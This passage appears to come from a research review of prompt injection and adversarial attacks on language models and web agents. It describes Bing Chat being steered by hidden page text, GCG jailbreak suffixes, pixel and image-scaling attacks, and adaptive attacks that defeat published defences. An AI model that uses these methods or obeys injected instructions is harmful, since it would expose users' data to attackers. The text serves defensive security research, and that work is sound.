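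Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) argued in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is not enough, because someone will find one that gets through, and anyone who can write a sentence can try. Strangers had already made a Twitter bot for remote jobs accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer. He added that a new version of the model may reopen holes that a developer had closed in the old one.

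Willison drew these conclusions from his experience of web security. His first post listed research on adversarial inputs as further reading, including a new paper whose title called such prompts "handcrafted adversarial examples", but he didn't use what had happened with image classifiers as evidence.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

In the early cases, the attacker typed the text into the program. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can instead leave instructions where somebody else's model will read them, as in the carpenter's case. They called this indirect prompt injection.

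They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. The Edge browser could show the assistant in a sidebar and let it read the open page. The researchers put instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display, and kept the page on their own computer so that no one else would come across it.

In one test, the hidden instructions gave the assistant only a goal, to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, and it worked out the conversation itself. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about his plans and his work. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. Once it had the name, it urged him to follow a link containing a scrambled version of it, which would have passed the name to the attacker.

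The researchers also built their own assistants on OpenAI's models, with simulated tools for email, search and memory. One assistant read a planted email and forwarded it to the user's contacts, where it could take over their assistants too. Another saved planted instructions in its memory and followed them again in a later session. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, sometimes worked but were much less effective in larger projects.

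These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible in a working product, but they reported no success rates. They also exposed a gap in Bing Chat's protection, because the assistant ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but accepted similar text from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues took most of their ideas from conventional computer security. They compared reading an untrusted page to running an unknown program, and they sorted possible harms into familiar types such as fraud, malware and intrusion. They mentioned research on attacks against machine learning mainly as a contrast, because those attacks usually needed powerful algorithms, whereas prompt injection needed only plain language.

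### Was the model safe or the attack weak?

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied methods from vision research to language models. They asked whether an aligned model, by which they meant one trained to be helpful and harmless, would stay harmless when someone searched systematically for the worst possible input.

In tests, two existing search methods for text, ARCA and GBDA, chose up to 30 tokens of a user's message to try to make a model produce a particular toxic phrase. ARCA, the stronger method, succeeded in up to 61% of cases on LLaMA, which had no alignment training, and in at most 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that did.

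Carlini had seen too many image defences pass weak tests to conclude from this result that alignment training works, so he and his colleagues checked the attacks on problems that they knew had solutions. They found such problems by running GPT-2, a small older model, on very many short texts and noting which ones led to an unusual next token. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama", but if the text before the name contains an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. The attack then had to find text that produced the rare continuation.

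ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA solved 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still solved only 31% and 10%. Trial and error had done better than gradient search, which Athalye and colleagues had listed as a sign of a faulty test for image classifiers. The low success rate on Vicuna therefore wasn't evidence that Vicuna was safe.

For models that accept images as well as text, Carlini and colleagues could use projected gradient descent on the pixels. Every model they tried produced the toxic text in every test. The attack could change the image by any amount, but this matters less than it would for a classifier, because a harmless assistant should not abuse its user whatever the image shows. They conjectured that a better search method would also make text-only models produce toxic text.

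### Twenty tokens and 256,000 trials

The better search appeared the following month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a request that the model would normally refuse. It looks for the suffix most likely to make the model open its answer by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The loss is

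L = −log p(opening | request + suffix),

the same kind of loss as in the guacamole attack. Suppose the opening has five tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 1%, the loss is about 23. If it gives each 90%, the loss is about 0.5, and the whole opening has a 59% chance of appearing.

An image attack would now move each pixel a little in the direction of the gradient. A token can't change a little, since the attacker can only exchange it for another, and the gradient is an unreliable guide to the effect of a whole exchange. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist:

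1. For each of the 20 positions, it picks the 256 replacement tokens that the gradient marks as most promising. That makes 5,120 possible exchanges.
2. It chooses 512 of these at random and runs the model on each, which gives the true loss.
3. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, computes a new gradient and starts again.

After 500 steps, the attack has made 256,000 trial runs for one suffix, whereas Mądry and colleagues attacked their image classifier with 20 gradient steps. Without the shortlist, a single step would take 640,000 runs, because the attack would have to try every possible exchange from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

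Zou and colleagues first used the search to make a model output an exact harmful sentence. It succeeded for 88% of sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, Meta's aligned chat model. AutoPrompt, the best earlier method, succeeded for 25% and 3%, although it differs only in choosing one position in advance and considering replacements only there. They then searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests. After training on 25 harmful requests, the suffix made Vicuna comply with 98% of 100 new requests and Llama 2 with 84%.

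The suffixes, made on open models, also transferred to commercial ones. The researchers tried several suffixes per request and counted a success if any worked, which happened for 87% of requests with GPT-3.5, 47% with GPT-4 and 2% with Claude 2. The high figure for GPT-3.5 may be a special case, because Vicuna's developers had trained their model on ChatGPT's answers, which made it an accidental substitute model. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that December, Kolter (2023) suggested that the models share fragile patterns because their training data is similar, as Ilyas and colleagues had proposed for images.

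Zou and colleagues explicitly compared language models with image classifiers. They noted that companies almost never use the best image defences, because these need too much computation, make more mistakes on ordinary images and protect only against narrowly defined attacks. If language models follow the same course, they argued, developers should look for a fundamentally different approach instead of repairing finished models. Their claim that detectors had "universally failed" in vision was overstated, because Carlini and Wagner had found that two of the ten they tested still helped on simple images.

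Many people asked why the GCG jailbreak mattered if it made a chatbot explain something that was already on the internet, and Kolter conceded that for chatbots it mattered little. He was concerned about larger systems in which a model processes text from strangers. A developer might mark outside text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. Kolter explained that an attacker can use GCG's search to find a string that makes the model treat the data as finished and follow whatever instructions come next. His team had also run the search against Llama Guard, Meta's detector of unsafe content, on the day of its release, and found a string that made it rate a request for bomb-making instructions as safe.

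### Carlini's warning

By 2024 Carlini was presenting the vision record as a warning. He gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, and called himself "the ghost of Christmas yet to come". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Over nine thousand papers in ten years made very limited progress on adversarial examples for image classifiers.
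2. Image researchers had a clear goal, which was to keep the original label, and a simple way to test any defence, which was gradient descent on the input.
3. Alignment researchers have neither. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automatic search would also need a score that changes gradually, and it would have to work on separate words.
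4. A problem that includes adversarial examples as one part is therefore likely to go even worse.

His advice was to choose problems that don't include it. "If it is, you're going to lose," he said of a problem that does.

Carlini supported the second premise by showing that changing a single character broke the Sabre defence. If experts publish such errors where testing is easy, they will presumably publish more where it is hard. He said he could judge an image defence in two days but doubted that anyone could do that for a language model.

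The first premise is open to some dispute, given what adversarial training achieved, but Carlini's point was that progress had slowed. In 2020, accuracy under attack had seemed on course to reach about 90% by the time of his talk.

Most of the audience worried about models that go wrong without an attacker. Carlini answered that an attacker gives a good estimate of the worst case. If an attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model won't do so by chance. A successful attack doesn't show that the model would fail without one, because the attack may use an input that would never arise by accident. Prompt injection involves a real attacker, so the argument applies to it more directly than to the failures that worried his audience.

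Whether his advice rules out secure agents depends on what "secure" means. If it means that a model never follows planted instructions, however a stranger words them, then securing an agent includes solving the adversarial-example problem. But the carpenter mainly needs to keep her invoices from reaching strangers, and a restriction on new addresses doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Why the vision record was at hand

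One reason for the comparison is that the same researchers worked on both image classifiers and language models. Carlini and Tramèr broke thirteen image defences together in 2020, and both helped test aligned models in 2023. Carlini and Nasr then worked on GCG with Kolter, who had helped prove the guarantee for randomised smoothing. Kolter joked that he thought he had left the field, only to be pulled back in. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, cites both the 2020 study and a prompt-injection defence that Wagner co-wrote.

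These researchers had also been looking for a more practical problem. Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared defences for image classifiers with the encryption standard AES. He called AES "basically perfect" within six years, whereas undergraduates were still breaking new image defences after more time than that. He also asked who the adversary was supposed to be, since nobody gains anything by making a classifier label a cat as guacamole, and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. Language models soon became such systems. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini said that a system's security matters only if people use it, and matters a lot if everyone does.

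Image classification also had an unusually measurable record. Researchers had published defences with exact claims, and others had tested those claims under the same bounds, which showed how often designers had been wrong and why. The early work on prompt injection consisted mostly of striking examples, so anyone deciding how far to trust a new defence had to look elsewhere for evidence. Image researchers had already asked the same question, which was whether a defence holds against the worst input an attacker can find. Google's 2025 report on defending its Gemini models also traces prompt injection back to adversarial examples.

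### SQL injection, deputies and scams

Security engineers had other precedents. SQL injection is the oldest one in this debate, and the comparison still appeals to many because engineers learned to prevent SQL injection fairly well. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future".

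In December 2025 David C, writing for the same agency, called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous. Both attacks get a system to treat data as an instruction. For example, a recruitment model may obey a sentence hidden in a CV that tells it to approve the CV. But a database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep the two completely separate. A language model has no such boundary, and training it to prefer certain instructions, or marking some text as data, doesn't enforce one. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, and that developers who expect one will fail to limit the damage.

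This argument from the model's design shows that nothing guarantees that a model will keep instructions and data apart. A model might still learn to do so almost perfectly, and David C says only that there is a good chance that it can't. Image classifiers are relevant to whether it can, because they also have no built-in protection against small changes to an image, and years of training them to resist such changes brought partial success on a task that looks easier.

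He still draws one lesson from SQL injection. Attackers were exploiting it widely by about 2010, when many websites already relied on databases, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same pattern as companies build language models into most of their software.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, an idea SC Media traces to Norm Hardy. In 1988, Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a directory of billing files. When a user told it to save its output over one of those files, it did, because it had the permission and no way to check whose authority it was using. Developers can fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C thinks they can't fix a language model, so he recommends reducing its authority. For instance, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger would. *Systems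 Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes a related comparison to programs that load new code while running.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and expects that it will probably never be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that posed as a routine follow-up about a company reorganisation and claimed that the reader's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The email worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. A filter would have to recognise such a plausible lie, often without the facts needed to do so. OpenAI models its defence on a customer-service worker who will sometimes believe a false story, but whose computer limits the size of refunds.

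The Decoder calls this comparison misleading, because people can learn to spot scams while prompt injection needs a technical fix. That is only partly convincing, since companies can train models too, and OpenAI reports that ChatGPT refuses most of the attacks the company knows of. A more serious weakness is that a scammer can't practise on an exact copy of the clerk, try 256,000 variations overnight and then use the winning one on thousands of other clerks. An attacker with an open model can do nearly the same, and the string that works may be gibberish that no clerk would act on. Image classifiers are the only one of these precedents in which researchers had already seen that kind of attack defeat one defence after another.

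## Do altered images work against agents that read screens?

Many agents that use a browser work partly or wholly from screenshots. A seller who uploads a product photo to an online shop therefore controls some of the pixels a shopper's agent receives, and can alter them with the methods that fooled image classifiers. These methods work very well on open models, whose weights anyone can download. On closed commercial models, they can change how the model interprets a picture but rarely make it do what the attacker wants. Readable text in the image works better.

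### From pixels to a click

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how a vision-language model usually processes images alongside text. The program first resizes the image, cuts it into tiles and rescales the brightness values. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, then turns each small patch into a list of numbers, and another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens. The model receives a single sequence of entries representing words and image patches.

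Each of these steps is arithmetic that a program can write in a form with usable slopes. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute the gradient of

L = −log p(target text | image, request)

with respect to every pixel and run projected gradient descent, as on a classifier. The target is now a piece of text instead of a label. Because the attacker changes pixels and not tokens, there is no need for GCG's long search.

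Before the model runs, an agent's program usually pairs the screenshot with a numbered list of things to click. Afterwards, it extracts a command such as "click 21" from the model's reply and discards the rest. To change what the agent does, an altered photo has to work despite the added list and change the extracted command.

Besides making faint pixel changes to an image, an attacker can put readable text or a pop-up on the screen, or hide content that appears only when the program shrinks the picture.

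### One product photo on a page

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested faint pixel changes on agents in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. They wrote 200 tasks, each with a user's goal, an attacker's goal and a program to check whether the attacker's goal was met. An attacker's goal might be to make the agent put a certain product in the basket or report the wrong price. The attacker could change one image, filling less than 5% of the page, by up to 16/256 of the brightness range. Every run began on the page with the altered image, so the success rates don't account for the chance that an agent never opens that page.

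The attack with the highest success rate targeted the captioner, a small model that some agents use to describe each image in words. The captioner's weights were public, so the researchers could use projected gradient descent to alter images so that it wrote the attacker's text, which it did in 92% of captions. The closed model running the agent then received that text as an injection. Agents running on GPT-4V carried out the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks, and agents running on GPT-4o did so in 31%.

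With no open component to attack, the researchers relied on transfer. They altered the photo to fool four versions of CLIP, an open model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The altered photo worked in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when it used the screenshot alone. Adding text to the product listing worked in 40%.

Adding a second model to check the agent's work reduced the 31% rate to 25%, but only if the checker never received the attacker's caption. When it did, the rate rose to 36%, because the checker approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some legitimate ones.

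### When the attacker has the weights

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only what the browser actually did and found that earlier pixel attacks succeeded in at most 17.4% of cases on average. One reason is that a product's number in the agent's list can change whenever the page loads, so a photo optimised to produce "click 3" fails if the product is now number 5.

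Their attack rebuilt the page at every step, putting the altered photo in a different position among different products and changing the target to the product's current number. The 3D-printed turtle came from the same idea, with varied poses and lighting instead of page layouts. They also limited the loss to the few tokens that the program extracts from the reply, which raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%.

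These figures cover 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, with pixel changes limited to 16/255. In every task, the agent had chosen a different item without the attack. A fixed instruction in the page's text succeeded in only 5 to 10% of cases, so pixel changes can be much more effective than untuned text. However, the researchers had full access to the agents' code and to the six open, mostly fairly old models that the agents ran on.

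The altered photos also worked 81 to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model they were made for, but only 4.5 to 23.8% of the time on other model families. Even in those families, the photos made the attacker's command more probable on every model tested, though usually not enough to change the click.

Attackers can also combine gradients on pixels with gradients on text. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches for a text suffix that produces a chosen reply whatever image comes with it. The method alternates between altering an image to make the current suffix fail and improving the suffix so that it works again. On four older open models, the suffixes succeeded in 32 to 64% of cases. The chosen replies were only a few words long, such as "Yes". The attack also assumes that a user copies a poisoned prompt, so it isn't an attack through the screen.

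### Seeing a dog is easier than calling a tool

Pixel attacks can still make closed models misdescribe images. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 gave the attacker's chosen description for 26% of images, compared with 7% under an earlier method. But these attacks take work. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) combines several substitute models because simpler transfer is less effective on commercial models, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) finds small GPT-5 models harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models.

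Making a closed model act is much harder. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave models a question about a scanned document and a tool to use only if the user's request required it. The attacker controlled the image of the document, and an attack succeeded only if the model called the tool with the exact function name and arguments the attacker wanted. The table shows the share of 100 test cases in which the attack succeeded.

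| What the attacker did to the image | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels without limit, using open models as substitutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Made faint pixel changes with a newer transfer method | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Wrote an ordinary instruction on it | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| Wrote the start of the desired reply on it | 6% | 4% | 32% |
| Did the same, then revised the wording after each failure | 47% | 47% | 85% |

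Chen and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because the output has to be exact. A model can describe a dog in many ways, but one wrong token can ruin a tool call. If an altered image raises the probability of each token in a 30-token call to 80%, the complete call appears about 0.1% of the time.

The zeros in the first row are poor evidence that closed models resist pixel changes. With no limit on the changes, the attack could in principle have drawn the same line of text that succeeded 47% of the time. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues treated it as a sign of a faulty test when an unlimited attack failed. Here the search on substitute models missed effective images that we know exist. A stronger test would need the gradients of the closed models, which outsiders can't compute.

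### Text that anyone can read

The most successful attack in the table adds one line at the top of the document. Like GCG, it is meant to make the model begin the desired reply, and the added line supplies the opening words. In each of up to 50 rounds, one language model proposes 32 wordings and another scores the results.

This takes less expertise than a pixel attack because it needs no weights or gradients, but the median successful attack on Claude Opus 4.7 still took 17 rounds. An attacker can reuse the results against other models. Lines found by attacking Claude produced the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini, with no further search.

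Images can also strengthen a text attack. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an assistant that can change files on its owner's computer, including its built-in warnings against injected instructions. Text messages alone never made GPT-5.5 overwrite a settings file as the attacker wanted, in 1,600 attempts per case. With an image added, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases.

Hiding the text from people makes it less effective on some models. When Chen and colleagues made the line almost the same colour as its background, the attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude but remained at 77% on Gemini. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that faint blue text on yellow could hijack the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. An injection can also use pictures instead of words. NVIDIA's researchers used picture puzzles, such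 as a cat next to a document for the command "cat", which displays a file. A filter that only extracts text from images would miss them.

Pop-ups can work without any search. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages with ordinary-looking notices, such as a request to sign in again. Each notice had a button that led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in page or a page asking for permissions, but the screenshot didn't show the button's link address. An undefended agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, did what the attacker wanted in 92% of runs when it had only screenshots, and in 89% when it also had a list of the page's buttons and fields.

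The researchers then tested 10 defences for the first kind of agent and 11 for the second. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could try up to ten versions of a pop-up. The attacker's average success rate was about 92% for both kinds of agent. Most of the defences had barely stopped the original pop-ups, so this average is weak evidence of how much adapting to the defences helped the attacker.

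The effect of adaptation is clearer with the detector SnapGuard. It had held attack success to 24% on agents that saw only screenshots and 16% on the others, but adapted pop-ups raised these rates to 78% and 81%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in some of the test screenshots had helped trigger. A decade earlier, the blank margins around handwritten digits had similarly made a detector of adversarial examples look effective.

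After being retrained on the attack pages, another detector stopped all the original pop-ups, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. The benchmark doesn't include agents built on the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

### Content that appears when the image shrinks

Programs often shrink large images before passing them to a model. If a program shrinks a picture to an eighth of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 64, an attacker can control the entire image the model receives by changing only the kept pixels, less than 2% of the total. A person looking at the altered full-size picture sees at most some specks. Other resizing methods blend neighbouring pixels with unequal weights, so the attacker mainly changes the pixels with the largest weights.

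Image-scaling attacks also come from image classification. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes an image that looks like one picture at full size and another when shrunk. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attacker needs no access to the model, because the attack targets only the resizing.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the method on Google's Gemini command-line tool. The shrunken image contained instructions that made the agent email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was set to approve every action automatically, and the user never saw the smaller version. The attack also worked on Google Assistant and several other products. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads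 instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users what the model will receive. It also recommends requiring confirmation before sensitive actions.

Feedback from the model makes these attacks more effective, as it does with visible text. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports 84.5% success on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the attack adjusted the image after each reply, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

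The threat depends heavily on how much the program shrinks the image. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated 300 scenes with text hidden in textures such as foliage or woven cloth. In 58.75% of cases, on average, four closed models couldn't read the text when the image was 512 pixels across but could after it was shrunk to 64. When it was shrunk only to 336 pixels, the rate was 5.6%. Models also didn't always obey the text they could read, and only about 4% of runs with web agents ended in the action the attacker wanted.

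### How much does a small bound matter?

Research on small perturbations applies directly to agents that run on open models or pass images through an open component. It also matters when an attacker can't use visible text, such as when a marketplace checks its sellers' photos or the user is watching the screen. When an agent works unattended, an attacker has little reason to keep perturbations within 16/255.

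Classifiers needed a bound on the size of the change to keep the right answer the same. Agents also don't need the bound for this purpose, because the user hasn't asked for the attacker's download, however large the pop-up is. If developers could prove that an agent's clicks never change when one photo changes by up to 16/255, the attack by Han and colleagues would fail, but the pop-ups and the line at the top of the document would still work.

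## What happened when agent defences faced adaptive attackers?

By 2025, designers had published dozens of defences against prompt injection, and many reported that their defence stopped almost every attack. Most had tested only against a fixed list of planted instructions. When researchers designed attacks for particular defences, most of those defences failed, as earlier defences for image classifiers had. Attack success rates still varied widely with the model behind the agent and what the attacker could observe.

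### A simulated office, bank and travel agency

Several of these studies use the test environment from *AgentDojo* (2024), for which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built four simulated applications: a workspace with email, calendar and files, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and a set of injection tasks, such as emailing a security code to the attacker. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application.

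| Application | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated data contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a web page. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the test can put the attacker's text where the agent will look. After the agent finishes, a short program compares the mailbox or bank account with its earlier state to check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker asked. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

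The test gives three scores:

- Utility without an attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The two utility scores are there because an agent that never opens its mail is safe from anything in it, but useless.

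In the first tests, the best agents completed fewer than 66% of user tasks even without an attack. One attack message addressed GPT-4o and its user by name and asked the model to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded in 47.7% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks. Getting either name wrong roughly halved that rate. Adding a detector reduced attack success to about 8%, but its false alarms stopped the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Making the model choose its tools before it read any outside text gave the lowest attack success rate, 7.5%.

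Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many defence designers just used the ones that came with it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection. Of the 37 about attacks, 14 used automated optimisation, yet designers still tested defences mainly on handwritten templates.

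### Eight defences on two small models

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from an existing benchmark. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker had access to the weights of the agent's model and of any detector, and used token searches such as GCG to find a string to place next to the planted instruction.

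To get past a detector, the string had to make the agent call the attacker's tool and make the detector miss the attack. The search optimised for both, much as Carlini and Wagner had fooled an image classifier and its detector together. One detector, a small model trained to recognise injections, had caught 61% of the original injections. It caught 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other. A second detector was a language model asked to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a text contained an attack. Its detection rate fell from 34% on one agent and 72% on the other to zero on both.

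Two of the defences were meant for attack strings produced by a search. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and it caught 65% of the gibberish that GCG normally produces. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a method that builds its string from more probable words, the filter caught 1%. The other defence paraphrases all outside text before the agent reads it, which should destroy a string whose exact wording matters. The researchers first found a string that worked on the agent, then found a second string that the paraphrasing model would turn into the first.

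Adaptive attacks succeeded against each of the eight defences in more than half of the cases. On the Llama agent, plain injections had succeeded in only 9% of cases with no defence, so tuned strings worked far better against the defended agent than ordinary text did against the undefended one.

This is strong evidence about the defences but weaker evidence about products, because the models were small, the attacker knew everything about them, and each test involved only one defence. Some cases also required two actions, first fetching private data and then sending it out. The strings made the first much more likely but hardly affected the second.

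### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers more defences and much stronger models. It appeared in 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. Its fourteen authors, who include Milad Nasr, Carlini and Tramèr, mostly work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or universities. They attacked ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, and their success rate was above 90% against most of the twelve. The original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority of these defences.

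Every attack repeats the same loop. It proposes some text, scores the result, selects the best attempts and uses them to make new proposals. The team used four versions:

- The gradient attack was GCG. The team used it on only one defence, because they consider gradients unreliable for text.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions per case and adjusted the model's weights to make successful proposals more likely. The model had no safety training, and its instructions included the method section of the paper describing the defence.
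- In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries to the agent per scenario.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

Automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring instead of breaking the defence. For example, one repeated a target phrase many times because this made the model more likely to echo it. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

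### Reminding the model whose request it is

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted text from outside text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. In the carpenter's case, the program would repeat her question about delivery times below the timber merchant's page.

With Spotlighting or sandwiching in place, AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. Contest participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

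Both defences are based on the assumption that planted text distracts the model from what the user wants. Many successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user. For example, an attacker could write in the comment on the merchant's page that the agent must forward the invoice to see delivery times. Repeating the carpenter's question doesn't help against this, and may give the agent another reason to forward the invoice.

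The 1% figure also overstates Spotlighting's effect, because it came from a test on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence barely helped even on the static test.

The third prompting defence, RPO, targets jailbreaks. It uses a gradient search to tune a piece of text against known attacks, then adds that text to the prompt. Attacks using reinforcement learning broke it in 98% of cases, and GCG broke it in 96%.

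### Training on attacks prepared in advance

Three of the defences train the model itself on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in outside text. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case. StruQ's test was easy for the attacker, who only had to make the model print a fixed phrase. Meta SecAlign's test required tool calls, but the search attack still raised the success rate from a reported 2% to 96%.

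Many of the successful attack texts imitated messages from the system that runs the agent. The team compares these defences to image classifiers that were trained on weak or previously prepared attacks and also failed against new ones. Training still slowed the attacker. The median successful search took 37 queries on Meta SecAlign and 14 on Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from.

### Screening the text first

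Four of the defences are detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial Google service whose workings are not public. The agent's program blocks whatever the detector flags.

The table gives AgentDojo results for the detectors, the prompting defences and MELON, which uses a secret signal. All columns except the last are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack figures come from a subset of 80 pairs, and the median excludes failed searches.

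| Defence | User tasks completed without attack | Success of standard attack | Success of search attack | Median queries to first success | Success of search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
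| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

Attackers got past three of the detectors about 90% of the time or more, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. The successful texts mostly read like routine office messages, such as a note that company policy requires a certain file to be deleted after a meeting is rescheduled. As with the request to forward the carpenter's invoice, only the context makes such a note an attack, and a detector that judges the text alone doesn't have that context. A stricter detector would also block real notes of this kind.

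PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from the agent receiving too little text to carry out either the user's task or the attacker's.

The last column shows why each defence should be compared with no defence. The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a designer who tested only that combination would have reported a perfect score for any of these defences. Under the search attack, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 19 to 28 percentage points. The team expects that running several searches per scenario would recover much of that reduction, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

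### Signals that the attacker isn't supposed to know

The last two defences are designed to detect injected instructions. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains an instruction, the model is expected to follow that instead and fail to repeat the key, in which case the defence rejects the text.

Data Sentinel's test used two labelling tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The attacker had to make the model do one when the user had asked for the other, without setting off the defence's trap. An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning failed with nearly all its early attempts, then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. The resulting texts redefined the user's task as the attacker's, and the defended model switched tasks about as reliably as one with no defence.

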